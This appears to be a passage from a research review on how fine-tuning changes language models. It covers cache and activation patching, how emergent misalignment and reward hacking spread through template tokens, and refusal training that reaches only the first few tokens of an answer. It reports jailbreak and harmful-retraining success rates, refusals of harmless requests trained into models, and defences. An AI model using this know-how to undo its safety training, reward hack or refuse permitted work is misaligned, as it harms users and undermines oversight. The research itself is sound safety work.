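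Patching in both directions helps to catch joint effects and backups. Once researchers have a complete hypothesis, Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend replacing everything *outside* the proposed circuit and checking that the behaviour survives. In a cross-model version, the fine-tuned model would keep its own activations in the chosen components and use the base model's everywhere else. If those components account for the whole change, the new behaviour should remain.

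A patching result applies only to the kind of prompt that produced it, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise using narrow contrasts when searching for components and a wide range of prompts when confirming a circuit. The confirming prompts should also be ones that weren't used in the search. Dalton tried 93 settings (31 layer boundaries with three lengths of text) on 16 problems, then tested the best one on 64 others, where it failed. Without the second test, that setting could easily have been mistaken for a discovery.

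A patching score means little without the number of components used to achieve it. Heimersheim and Nanda consider recovering 80% of the performance with 1% of the components more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%.

### Which claims need more than a patch

With suitable controls, patching alone can support the first two claims in this table for the kinds of prompt tested. The other claims need further evidence.

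| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| These activations carry part of the change in behaviour | A patch from the fine-tuned model into the base model |
| The fine-tuned model depends on these activations | A patch from the base model into the fine-tuned model |
| The change is in this component's own weights | Weight swaps, both alone and together with earlier components |
| Both models use the same mechanism | Successful patches at several intermediate steps, and evidence that the same connections link them |
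| Fine-tuning built a new mechanism | Evidence that the base model lacks a necessary step, even after rescaling its components and allowing for rotated activations |
| An old capability survives | Fast relearning compared with a model that never had the capability, or recovery of the capability after a small edit |
| A particular training method caused the change | Models trained with and without that method, with the same data and settings |

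The last claim is the hardest to support with released models, because their developers usually change several things at once. Dalton points out that Olmo's successive checkpoints differ in training data and other choices as well as the training objective. Even a perfect patch between two of them could not show which of these changes caused the difference.

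## Which parts of the input carry the fine-tuned behaviour

Most of the experiments so far test which components carry a change, but researchers can also test which tokens carry it. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to answer English questions in German. It may have changed how the model processes the prompt, so that the keys and values of the prompt tokens already make a German answer more likely. Or it may have changed mainly how the model produces each new token. The answers could look the same in both cases, but researchers can distinguish the two by swapping the KV cache, so that one model processes the prompt and the other writes the answer.

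### Cache swaps on twelve tasks

Loos and Eberle ran this test on Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. All three base models are already instruction-tuned. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune a separate copy of each model for each of 12 tasks:

- Four tasks teach conventions: answering in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step despite an instruction to give only the final number.
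- Four teach dispositions: agreeing with false claims (sycophancy), and three versions of emergent misalignment.
- Four teach capabilities: turning shipping records into JSON, parsing sentences into labelled trees, and converting Georgian or Hungarian spelling into phonetic symbols.

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that results from fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) credits the discovery to Betley and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated prompts after it was trained on insecure code. Loos and Eberle trained their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports, then asked them open-ended questions on other subjects.

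With the fine-tuned model's cache, the base models adopted most of the conventions, although Qwen2.5 wrote only about 48% of its answers in lowercase. Dispositions also largely transferred. Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time after training on bad medical advice, compared with 0% for the base model. When the fine-tuned model supplied the cache for both the prompt and the answer, the base model's rate rose to 4.8%, a recovery score of about 0.67. Capabilities mostly did not transfer, although the phonetic tasks partly did.

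The reverse swap gave a matching pattern. With the base model's cache, the fine-tuned models mostly lost the conventions and dispositions but kept much of the capabilities. Loos and Eberle sort the results by whether the fine-tuned cache is enough to produce a behaviour and whether the fine-tuned model needs it:

| | Fine-tuned model needs its own cache | Fine-tuned model does not need it |
|---|---|---|
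| **Cache is enough for the base model** | German, lowercase, refusal, misalignment, sycophancy, step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen models | Step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
| **Cache is not enough** | Misalignment in the Qwen models, if the swap leaves out the last prompt token | JSON, sentence parsing, phonetic conversion |

The grouping is rough. Llama's step-by-step reasoning is a weak example of a behaviour carried in both places, because the base model already reasoned this way fairly often. The table also understates how much the capabilities depend on the cache. When the base model supplied the cache for the answer as well as the prompt, performance on JSON and sentence parsing fell sharply, and between 17% (Qwen2.5) and 41% (Qwen3.5) of the parsing answers ended in incoherent loops of labels or brackets.

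A parsing answer is a nested structure, so the model has to keep track of what it has opened and closed. In the runs that looped, the fine-tuned model could access its own half-written answer only through keys and values computed by the base model. The base model had never learned this notation, which may be why the fine-tuned model lost track. The other swaps caused almost no loops, and on some of the tasks a language model rated the coherence of the patched models' answers at an average of 97 to 99 out of 100, so broken text can't explain most of the results.

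### A few template tokens

To find out which tokens matter, Loos and Eberle started with none of the donor's cache and added it one token at a time, from the beginning of the prompt. At each step they measured how closely the recipient's predictions for a fixed answer matched those of each original model:

$$s = \frac{D_{\text{base}}}{D_{\text{base}} + D_{\text{fine-tuned}}}$$

Here $D$ is the average KL divergence between the patched predictions and those of the named model. A score of 0 means the predictions match the base model's, and 1 means they match the fine-tuned model's. Divergences of 0.3 from the base model and 0.1 from the fine-tuned model give a score of 0.75, but so do divergences of 3 and 1, where the patched model resembles neither. The score is therefore a better measure of where predictions change than of whether the behaviour appears.

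In Qwen2.5, much of the fine-tuned cache's effect came from the system prompt, the standing instruction before the user's message. For most conventions and two of the three misalignment tasks, the score rose quickly at some chat-template tokens and at the tokens that spell the model's name. The user's message added little. The template tokens between that message and the answer, especially the last one, shifted the score further, and this shift was large for the dispositions.

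Qwen3.5 has no system prompt by default, and almost all of the change in its score for conventions and dispositions came at the last nine template tokens. When the fine-tuned model supplied everything up to the end of the user's message, the base model's score was still between 0.02 and 0.17.

These tokens are all identical in every training example. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning encodes the behaviour at positions that are always present, where it can influence whatever the model generates next. This fits their training method, which computed the loss only on the answers. Training therefore favoured changes to prompt processing that improved the answers, and a change at a token that appears in every prompt can improve all of them.

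A jump in the score at the last template token doesn't show that the change begins there, since that token can carry information from earlier ones. Loos and Eberle cite related work in which Minder and colleagues recovered much of a chat model's output distribution by using its activations at the template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. That result doesn't show where the change begins either, for the same reason.

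### Stronger training

Loos and Eberle's results depend on the LoRA learning rate, which was $10^{-5}$ in their main experiments. When given the base model's cache, the Qwen2.5 model trained to answer in German stopped doing so if it had been trained at learning rates up to $10^{-5}$, but it still answered in German 64% of the time at $10^{-4}$ and 86% at $2 \times 10^{-4}$. When given the fine-tuned model's cache, the base model answered in German 78–97% of the time at every LoRA learning rate compared. Stronger training therefore seems to put the behaviour in both the cache and the model that uses it, so replacing one leaves the behaviour in the other.

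Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, had the same effect at lower learning rates. At $10^{-5}$, the fine-tuned model answered in German 60–62% of the time when given the base model's cache. At $3 \times 10^{-5}$ it did so 97% of the time, but the base model answered in German only 21% of the time when given the fine-tuned model's cache. At that rate, most of the behaviour came from the weights that generate the answer. LoRA rank mattered only at a higher learning rate. At $5 \times 10^{-5}$, German persisted in 10–17% of answers for ranks up to 8 and in 65% for rank 512.

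The same behaviour can thus be mainly in the cache, mainly in the generating weights, or in both, depending on how the developer trains the model. The capabilities were more consistent. Even at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, the fine-tuned cache never led the base model to a correct answer on JSON or sentence parsing.

### How narrow training spreads

Template tokens may help explain emergent misalignment. Training on bad medical advice uses only medical questions, but the same template surrounds questions on every other subject. If fine-tuning changes the keys and values of the template tokens, the change will be present whatever the user asks.

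*The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* (2026), by Jiachen Zhao and colleagues, tests this idea. According to Loos and Eberle, Zhao's group restored aligned answers in misaligned fine-tuned models by replacing their cache with the base model's at every position before the user's question. After the same swap, a model that had learned to give terse answers wrote long ones again, so the effect isn't specific to misalignment. The group then added a penalty to the training loss that keeps the keys and values at template positions close to the base model's, which reduced the unwanted spread.

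A swap that stops before the user's question may not work in every model. In Loos and Eberle's Qwen3.5 experiments, using the base model's cache up to the end of the user's message left the fine-tuned model's predictions almost unchanged, with scores of 0.98 to 1.00. A penalty for such a model would need to cover the template tokens after the message.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, report a similar result for the residual stream. They trained a model on financial advice with a defence against misalignment, but about 32% of its answers were still misaligned. Copying the base model's activations into the prompt positions reduced the misalignment, especially at earlier layers. They call this weak but consistent evidence.

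If changes at shared tokens make a behaviour spread, changes at the tokens of one system prompt should confine it to that prompt. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested this with 120 fine-tuned models, covering four behaviours, 15 system prompts and two instruction-tuned base models. They included mentioning goblins as one of the behaviours because OpenAI had reported that creature metaphors, rewarded under a "nerdy" persona, had spread to other conversations.

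They measured how narrow each behaviour was by taking its rate under the training prompt and subtracting its average rate under other system prompts. For example, Qwen3-4B trained to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, a gap of 16.6 points. In another experiment, training under a "playful mentor" prompt gave a gap of 61.9 points.

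They tested two of the behaviours, goblins and reward hacking (here, writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones), by copying the base model's residual stream into each fine-tuned model, one layer at a time. They patched either the system prompt and the header of the user's turn, or the header that opens the assistant's turn. Narrow behaviours depended more on the system prompt and user header, and broad ones more on the assistant header, which is the same in every conversation.

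This fits the idea that shared tokens spread a behaviour, but it is a correlation across models, and Zhao and colleagues ran each patched model under its own training prompt. A more direct test would patch the assistant header while a model runs under a different system prompt and check whether the behaviour disappears.

Their training experiments are stronger evidence that a prompt's relation to the model's default behaviour affects how far behaviour trained under that prompt spreads to others. They first trained a model to respond to ordinary web text under the "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no system prompt. When they then trained it to reward hack under the mentor prompt, the gap fell from 18.5 points to −0.1, so the hacking spread completely to other prompts.

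They also limited the spread by penalising changes in the model's responses under its default prompt. After supervised training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B's average rate of reward hacking under other prompts was 69.5% without the penalty and 10.7% with it, while the rate under the training prompt stayed high. In reinforcement learning, a similar penalty reduced hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under all four prompts they tried, including the training prompt. Unlike the penalty in the piggyback study, this one acts on the model's outputs, so its success is not evidence about which tokens carry the behaviour.

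### Information that the answers do not use

Laubrock studied the task of judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Unlike tasks such as answering in German, which hardly depend on what the user's text says, this one requires the model to assess the text, so fine-tuning could change how the model represents the text or how it turns that representation into an answer. He compared six pretrained models of 4 to 12 billion weights to their released fine-tuned versions.

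He measured performance with $d'$, which is 0 at chance and negative if a model tends to rank the texts the wrong way round:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUC})$$

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human text. The function $z$ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal curve. A $d'$ of −0.50 therefore means that the AI text gets the higher score about 36% of the time. Laubrock calculated the scores from the probabilities of the two answer words because many models gave the same answer to nearly every text.

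Linear probes recovered the information, with a median $d'$ ranging from 1.35 for short chat messages to 3.70 for textbook summaries. But the models' own answers were often near or below chance, and fine-tuning lowered their $d'$ by 0.34 on average. Classifiers that only counted words did at least as well as the probes, so the cues were shallow.

Laubrock then swapped the residual stream between base models and their SFT versions, using different parts of the prompt. On the textbook summaries, the base version of OLMo 2, an open 7B model, had a $d'$ of −0.12, and the SFT version had −0.50. At layer 16 of 32, copying the activations for the text itself changed almost nothing. Copying those for the question and answer cue after the text had a large effect in both directions. The SFT model rose to 0.04 with the base model's activations, and the base model fell to −0.61 with the SFT model's.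 The recovery scores are

$$\frac{0.04 + 0.50}{-0.12 + 0.50} \approx 1.42 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{-0.61 + 0.12}{-0.50 + 0.12} \approx 1.29$$

Both are above 1, partly because the gap is only 0.38. The effect of the text positions could also have ended before layer 16, once later tokens had attended to the text. Laubrock checked this by repeating the swap at 12 layers. In OLMo 2, the text positions did not transfer the difference at any of them. In Apertus, an open 8B model, copying the SFT model's activations at these positions into the base model transferred 22–46% of the difference at layers 2 to 12, and none from layer 14 onwards.

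Some hybrids behaved unlike either original model. Apertus had a $d'$ of 0.43 before SFT and −0.04 after it. A hybrid with the first eight layers from the SFT version and the rest from the base version scored −0.50, and one with only the first layer from the SFT version scored 0.73. Laubrock built similar hybrids for a test of factual statements that SFT had barely affected, and they stayed close to the range of the original models. But the models did well on that test, and he notes that judgements near chance are easier to disturb. The swaps are therefore better evidence of where the difference is than of how much each part of the prompt contributes.

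### A judgement that fine-tuning repaired

Fine-tuning had the opposite effect when Laubrock asked models whether negated statements were true, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in every base model. But the base OLMo 2's own answers had a $d'$ of only 0.80, and the base Apertus's had −0.88, meaning it tended to rank true statements below false ones. After SFT, $d'$ rose to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and to 4.54 for Apertus, the highest score possible with this set.

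A further test suggests what was wrong. A probe trained on simple statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", ranked negated statements the wrong way round in both base models. It seemed to detect whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the word "not". After SFT, the same kind of probe ranked negated statements correctly. Laubrock did not test whether each answer followed this signal.

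The location of the repair differed between the models. The table shows recovery scores for copying parts of the SFT version's residual stream into the base version of OLMo 2.

| Layer | Statement only | Only the tokens after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 12 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 14 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.33 | 0.97 |

Patching in the fine-tuned model's representation of the statement at layer 12 fixed most of the base model's answers, even though the base model's own layers did all the later computation. In later layers, the repair came instead from patching the tokens after the statement, which attend to it. In Apertus, patching the statement never produced more than 23% of the repair, while patching the tokens after it produced 96% by layer 10.

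In the usual prompt, the question came before the statement, so it might have affected how OLMo 2 processed the statement. Laubrock therefore put the statement first. The statement's activations still carried 75% of the repair at layer 12, which means that SFT had changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement even when no question comes before it.

The training data may explain why fine-tuning helped one judgement and harmed the other. Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge whether something was true in OLMo 2's SFT data, and none to judge whether an AI had written a text. To test the influence of training examples, he fine-tuned the base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 news texts correctly labelled as written by a human or an AI. Adding the labelled texts raised $d'$ from −0.30 to 4.28 on new news texts and from −0.12 to 1.39 on textbook summaries,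 but lowered it from 0.04 to −0.58 on chat messages.

The fine-tuned model's performance dropped on chat messages, where cues that mark AI writing in news pointed to the wrong answer. Its scores for individual chats closely tracked those of a news probe taken from the base model, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Training on labelled news apparently taught the model to use information it already represented, even where that information was misleading. But the run without labelled texts didn't reproduce the harm done by OLMo 2's official SFT, so the cause of that harm is still unknown.

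### What this means for the three views

Behaviours that transfer with the cache are good evidence that fine-tuning reuses existing abilities. When the base model writes German with the fine-tuned model's prompt cache, its own weights produce every word. Loos and Eberle compare this to learned steering and note that an explicit instruction can produce all four conventions about as well as fine-tuning does. The cache therefore has roughly the same effect as a sentence in the system prompt.

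Their refusal task also directly demonstrates the bypass view. The base model can answer harmless requests, but it refuses them when it reads the fine-tuned model's cache, even though its own weights are unchanged. After gentle training, the fine-tuned model mostly stops refusing when it reads the base model's cache. At a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, however, the fine-tuned model refused every request even with the base cache, so a bypass need not depend on the prompt alone. Loos and Eberle also cite a study in which instruction-tuned models mostly became more harmful when they reused their base models' caches. This suggests that ordinary safety training depends partly on how a model processes the prompt.

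When a capability stays with the weights, fine-tuning may have built a new mechanism, but the failed transfer doesn't prove it. The JSON task uses key names and codes that appear only in the training data, so fine-tuning had to store new information, as it did with the invented films. The model could still retrieve that information through a mechanism it already had. Caches can also carry capabilities, since Loos and Eberle cite other work in which caches trained for the purpose matched the accuracy of fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

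The repair of negated statements shows that fine-tuning can also change how a model processes the prompt in ways that go beyond a learned instruction. In OLMo 2, SFT changed the representation of the statement itself, and the base model's later layers could already use the new representation. The base model may already have been combining "not" with the fact at the statement's tokens, but too weakly, which would fit the strengthening view, or SFT may have built that step. Probes found the combined information at the end of the prompt in the base model, but this doesn't show whether the model had computed it at the statement.

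## Whether bypassed capabilities make alignment fragile

Safety training seems to leave many harmful capabilities in a model's weights, so the alignment it produces may not last. The argument for this has four steps:

1. The capability is still in the weights.
2. A small change to the input or the weights is enough to bring it back.
3. Sooner or later someone will make such a change, on purpose or by accident.
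4. The alignment will therefore fail.

The second and third steps depend on who makes the change. A user who writes an unusual prompt can change only the input. A developer who fine-tunes a chat model to summarise conversations changes its weights, but doesn't intend to make it less safe. Someone who has the weights and wants to restore the harmful behaviour can retrain the model for as long as their data and computing power allow. A model that withstands one of these changes can still fail under another.

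### What unlearning leaves behind

Some evidence already supports the first step. Toxicity returned in GPT-2 after a small edit, and small counting models quickly relearned skills that fine-tuning had hidden. Unlearning is a harder test because it is meant to remove knowledge from a model, whereas safety training only has to keep the model from outputting it.

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, applied two unlearning methods, one of them DPO, to OLMo-7B and to Llama-2-7B-chat, which is already instruction-tuned. They tried to make each model forget ten well-known concepts. Then they put parts of the original model back into the unlearned one, five neighbouring layers at a time, and asked questions about the concepts. Restoring neuron activations or attention outputs in this way is cross-model patching, while restoring value vectors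 is a weight swap. They scored each restoration with

$$1 - \frac{\text{MSE}(\text{restored},\, \text{original})}{\text{MSE}(\text{unlearned},\, \text{original})}$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between two models' logits over the next 30 tokens. Squaring makes this score higher than an ordinary recovery score. A patch that halves every difference cuts the squared differences to a quarter, so it scores 0.75. A score of 0.8 corresponds to closing about 55% of each difference.

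Restoring the value vectors scored below 0.001 at every depth. Restoring attention outputs scored above 0.3 in the later layers, and restoring neuron activations in just the last two or three layers scored 0.8 or more. Restoring both activations and attention outputs peaked above 0.9. Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning changes how a model retrieves knowledge but does not erase the knowledge.

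The value-vector result could mean that unlearning hardly changed these vectors, or that the restored vectors never received the activations they needed. The activation result helps decide between these explanations. The unlearned model's own value vectors produced much of the original output when they received the original activations, so they must still work. But the original model had already recalled the answer before it computed the activations in its last layers. The patch therefore shows that the unlearned model can still express the answer, but is weaker evidence that it could still look the answer up. It is also no evidence for or against the second step of the argument, because anyone who can patch from the original model doesn't need the unlearned one.

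The more the unlearning changed a model's answers about the target concepts, the more it also changed answers to unrelated questions. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) describe a similar pattern, in which existing methods tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the model's general abilities.

### Safety in the first few words

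The most influential evidence for the second step comes from comparing the outputs of models, without patching. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. They call this shallow alignment, where "shallow" refers to a token's position in the answer, not to the layers of the network.

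Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To see what training had changed later in an answer, Qi and colleagues ran chat models and their pretrained versions on the same harmful answers and measured the KL divergence between their next-token predictions at each position. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones.

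The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is a product of two parts:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose the first token has a probability of 0.5 and the rest of the answer, given that token, has a probability of 0.2. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.1. If training lowers only the first probability to 0.001, the whole answer becomes 500 times less likely. But if the first token appears anyway, the rest still has a probability of 0.2.

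Pretrained models already have most of what such a shortcut requires. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but when its answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. In Gemma-7B it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Text that starts as a refusal commonly continues as one, so safety training can prevent many harmful answers just by making the model start with a refusal.

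Qi and colleagues also explain why safety training would mainly change how a response begins. People who write example answers don't start to help with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for what would follow one.

Some of the concentration of divergence at the start of a response might appear after any instruction tuning, because chat models differ from pretrained models in format as well as safety. Format probably matters most in the choice of how to begin, since later tokens depend heavily on the text already written, which both models share.

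A model can also detect harm without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested this by taking the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, inserting them partway through an answer, and reading the activations there. It reports that these activations separate harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer gets longer. This information is present throughout, but in an ordinary answer it apparently has little effect on the next word.

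### How easily safety fails

Qi and colleagues got harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat in 37–84% of cases by using unusual inputs. A small amount of deliberate retraining raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to almost 90%. The second step of the argument therefore holds for this model and these two threats.

Benign fine-tuning had less consistent effects. Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on conversation summaries, to 15.4% after training on database queries, and to only 3.3% after training on school maths. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT started at 1.8% and never went above 2.9% on the same three tasks. How much benign fine-tuning erodes safety therefore depends on both the model and the data.

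The third step depends on who can change the model's weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that a company that keeps its weights private can also monitor and filter the model's inputs and outputs. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can change them, and we can reasonably assume that somebody will try if the model is popular. Deliberately retraining a private model requires either stealing the weights or using a fine-tuning service that the company controls.

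Making a model willing to answer can take very little data if it only has to start its answers differently, but teaching it specialist knowledge it lacks takes good text on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining such text could become the main obstacle for an attacker, and suggest that collecting it might cost tens of thousands of dollars. They base this estimate on WMDP, the research collection that supplied their biology texts and test questions, which cost over $200,000 to make in total.

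### Why a remaining capability is not yet a failure

A capability can be in the weights and still take a lot of training to reach. This distinction is behind much of the dispute over the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that alignment teaches the model which formats to use with people. Lambert and other critics take this to mean that a little fine-tuning should be enough to reach a model's best performance, and they point to tasks where performance keeps improving with much more training.

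*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) attributes the dispute partly to vague terms and suggests measuring the length of the shortest program that gets strong performance from a given model. In experiments with two families of open models, post-training made this program far shorter. On this account, the pretrained model already has the ability, and post-training makes it much easier to use.

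Safety training could instead lengthen the program needed for a harmful ability. Knowing that the ability is "still in the weights" would then be of little use unless we also knew how much longer the program had become. In one group of the small counting models, recovering the hidden skill took only about a third less time than learning it from scratch.

Another objection is that a model may need some harmful knowledge to refuse harmful requests. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in. They pretrained models without medical text, then taught them to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. A model that had never seen the medical tokens refused new medical questions about twice as often as a model trained on everything, with no notable increase in other refusals. When the researchers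 removed whole documents instead of single tokens, the model learned the task badly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

A model can sometimes recognise a topic it knows nothing about. Rathi and Radford suspect it learns to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. This works for refusing a whole subject but not for finer distinctions. Linear probes on the filtered models were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. A chat model that explains the history of bombs but won't help build one has to distinguish between requests on the same subject, which probably requires knowing something about it.

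The last objection is that alignment aims at what a model is disposed to do, so it has not failed if a model could write something harmful but reliably doesn't. Similarly, we don't count a pharmacist's knowledge of lethal doses as a flaw in their character. The question is then whether the disposition is stable. The cache swaps by Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning sometimes only activates a behaviour the base model could already produce. If a safe disposition was also activated by fine-tuning rather than created by it, a little more training could activate a different one.

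### Remedies and what they change

The proposed remedies act at different points, and some need the cooperation of whoever trains the model next.

| Remedy | What it changes | Who has to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper safety training | What the model does after an answer has started badly | The original developer |
| Constraints on later fine-tuning | Which changes further training can make | Whoever fine-tunes the model |
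| Filtering pretraining data | What the model knows | The original developer |

To deepen the safety training of Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qi and colleagues trained it further on 256 harmful requests. The model had to refuse immediately in half the cases and after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer in the other half. They mixed in ordinary instructions, paired with the model's own earlier responses, to keep it useful.

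On the same unusual inputs as before, the rate of harmful answers fell from 37–84% to 1–19%. The new model's win rate in a standard comparison of answer quality against an older model dropped only from 51.8% to 49.5%. It also lost less safety than the original after fine-tuning on harmless data, though it was still vulnerable to deliberate retraining. This experiment is better evidence for the shallow account than the divergence measurement, because the researchers changed the depth of the training and robustness changed with it.

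*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) extended alignment further into the answer by a different method, preference training in stages. Across three models, the staged training suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO. Between positions 20 and 100 of the answer, the average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. Neither method is designed to remove knowledge from the model.

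**Constraints on later fine-tuning.** If safety depends on the first few tokens, protecting those tokens during fine-tuning should preserve it. Qi and colleagues tested this by multiplying the usual training gradient at each answer position $t$ by a weight:

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the probability of the training token $y_t$ under the original chat model, and $\pi_\theta$ is its probability under the model in training. The two are equal at first, so the weight is 1. As training makes a token more likely, the weight shrinks and training at that position slows. With $\beta_t = 2$, the setting for tokens 2 to 5, a token that has become 2.7 times as likely has a weight of about 0.24. With $\beta_t = 0.1$, the setting after the fifth token, the same increase gives a weight of 0.95.

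This constraint kept Llama's rate of harmful answers at or below 3.2% on the three harmless tasks. The model learned two of these tasks almost as well as with ordinary training, but on the third, maths, it scored 37.4% instead of 41.7%. When the training data were harmful, the rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the constraint. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could impose the constraint on its customers, but someone who holds the weights could leave it out.

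*BLOCK-EM* targets emergent misalignment by protecting internal features instead of output tokens. The researchers first compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad financial advice. They used a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 to find features that had changed between the two, and kept 20 that could both cause misalignment in the first model and reduce it in the second.

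They then fine-tuned the original model again with an extra penalty. For a feature that misalignment strengthens, with activation $z$, the penalty is

$$\max\left(0,\; z_{\text{fine-tuned}} - z_{\text{base}}\right)^2$$

If the base model's activation is 2 and training pushes it to 5, the penalty is 9. If training lowers it to 1, there is no penalty. For features that misalignment weakens, the penalty applies to decreases instead. The features found using financial advice also worked for other kinds of bad training data. One setting of the penalty cut emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of data. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models still learned most of the narrow task.

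The protection wore off when training went on for longer, and patching helped to show why. Changes to the layers after the blocked one were neither necessary for the misalignment nor enough to sustain it. Misalignment still returned when the researchers froze those layers. They also took a model in which it had returned and replaced its residual stream at layer 20 with the base model's for each token it generated. The misalignment disappeared, even though the later layers kept their fine-tuned weights.

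This points to layer 20 or earlier, but a patch of the whole residual stream can't show which features carried the behaviour. The researchers repeated their search in the model where misalignment had returned, and found new features at layer 20 that could also control it. Blocking these together with the original 20 features kept misalignment lower in longer training. They attribute the return of misalignment to the model learning another route through the same layer. This suggests a general limit on blocking, since a penalty covers only the routes that someone has already found. The piggyback study's penalty on template tokens could have the same limit, though it covers positions in the text rather than particular features.

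Filtering the pretraining data is the most direct way to attack the first step of the argument, because it aims to keep the model from ever learning the capability. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter used a list of key terms, which cut 8–9% of the documents. A more selective version added a classifier to check the flagged documents, and even this took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

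The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on about 300 million tokens. The best safeguards the researchers added after pretraining withstood less than a tenth as much. Harmless fine-tuning also quickly undid those safeguards but did not affect the filtered models. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was in their prompt, and no combination of defences in the study held against every attack. O'Brien and colleagues also accept that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms.

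Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found filtering much easier to undo. They used medicine as the unwanted subject. A filtered model with 1 billion weights needed about 100,000 tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. This result is hard to compare with that of O'Brien's group, who tested whether models could answer questions. A model can probably improve at predicting medical articles by learning their style and vocabulary, well before it learns the facts in them. The models also differed in size and training length.

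Glarou and Jaggi then went beyond filtering. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, they added one that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Undoing this took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as undoing filtering alone, but still only about 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining.

The early evidence on size is mostly encouraging for filtering. Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights and found that filtering had more effect on the larger ones. Their largest model with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the advantage of active suppression over filtering grew from 3 times at 113 million weights to 20 times at 1 billion. But Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less retraining to catch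 up, as a share of their pretraining, whichever method they used. These trends come from models far smaller than today's leading ones, and the largest in *Deep Ignorance* and *BLOCK-EM* have only 7 to 8 billion weights.

Filtering also seems to suit some kinds of alignment better than others. In work that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, removing toxic and other harmful text from pretraining sometimes left models easier to trick after safety training. They suggest that precise knowledge, such as a laboratory technique, comes from a few documents that a filter can catch. A tendency such as toxicity doesn't depend on precise knowledge, and a model may have to understand it to avoid it. GPT-2's swearing is a tendency of this kind, so a filter would probably not have been a good substitute for the training that bypassed it.
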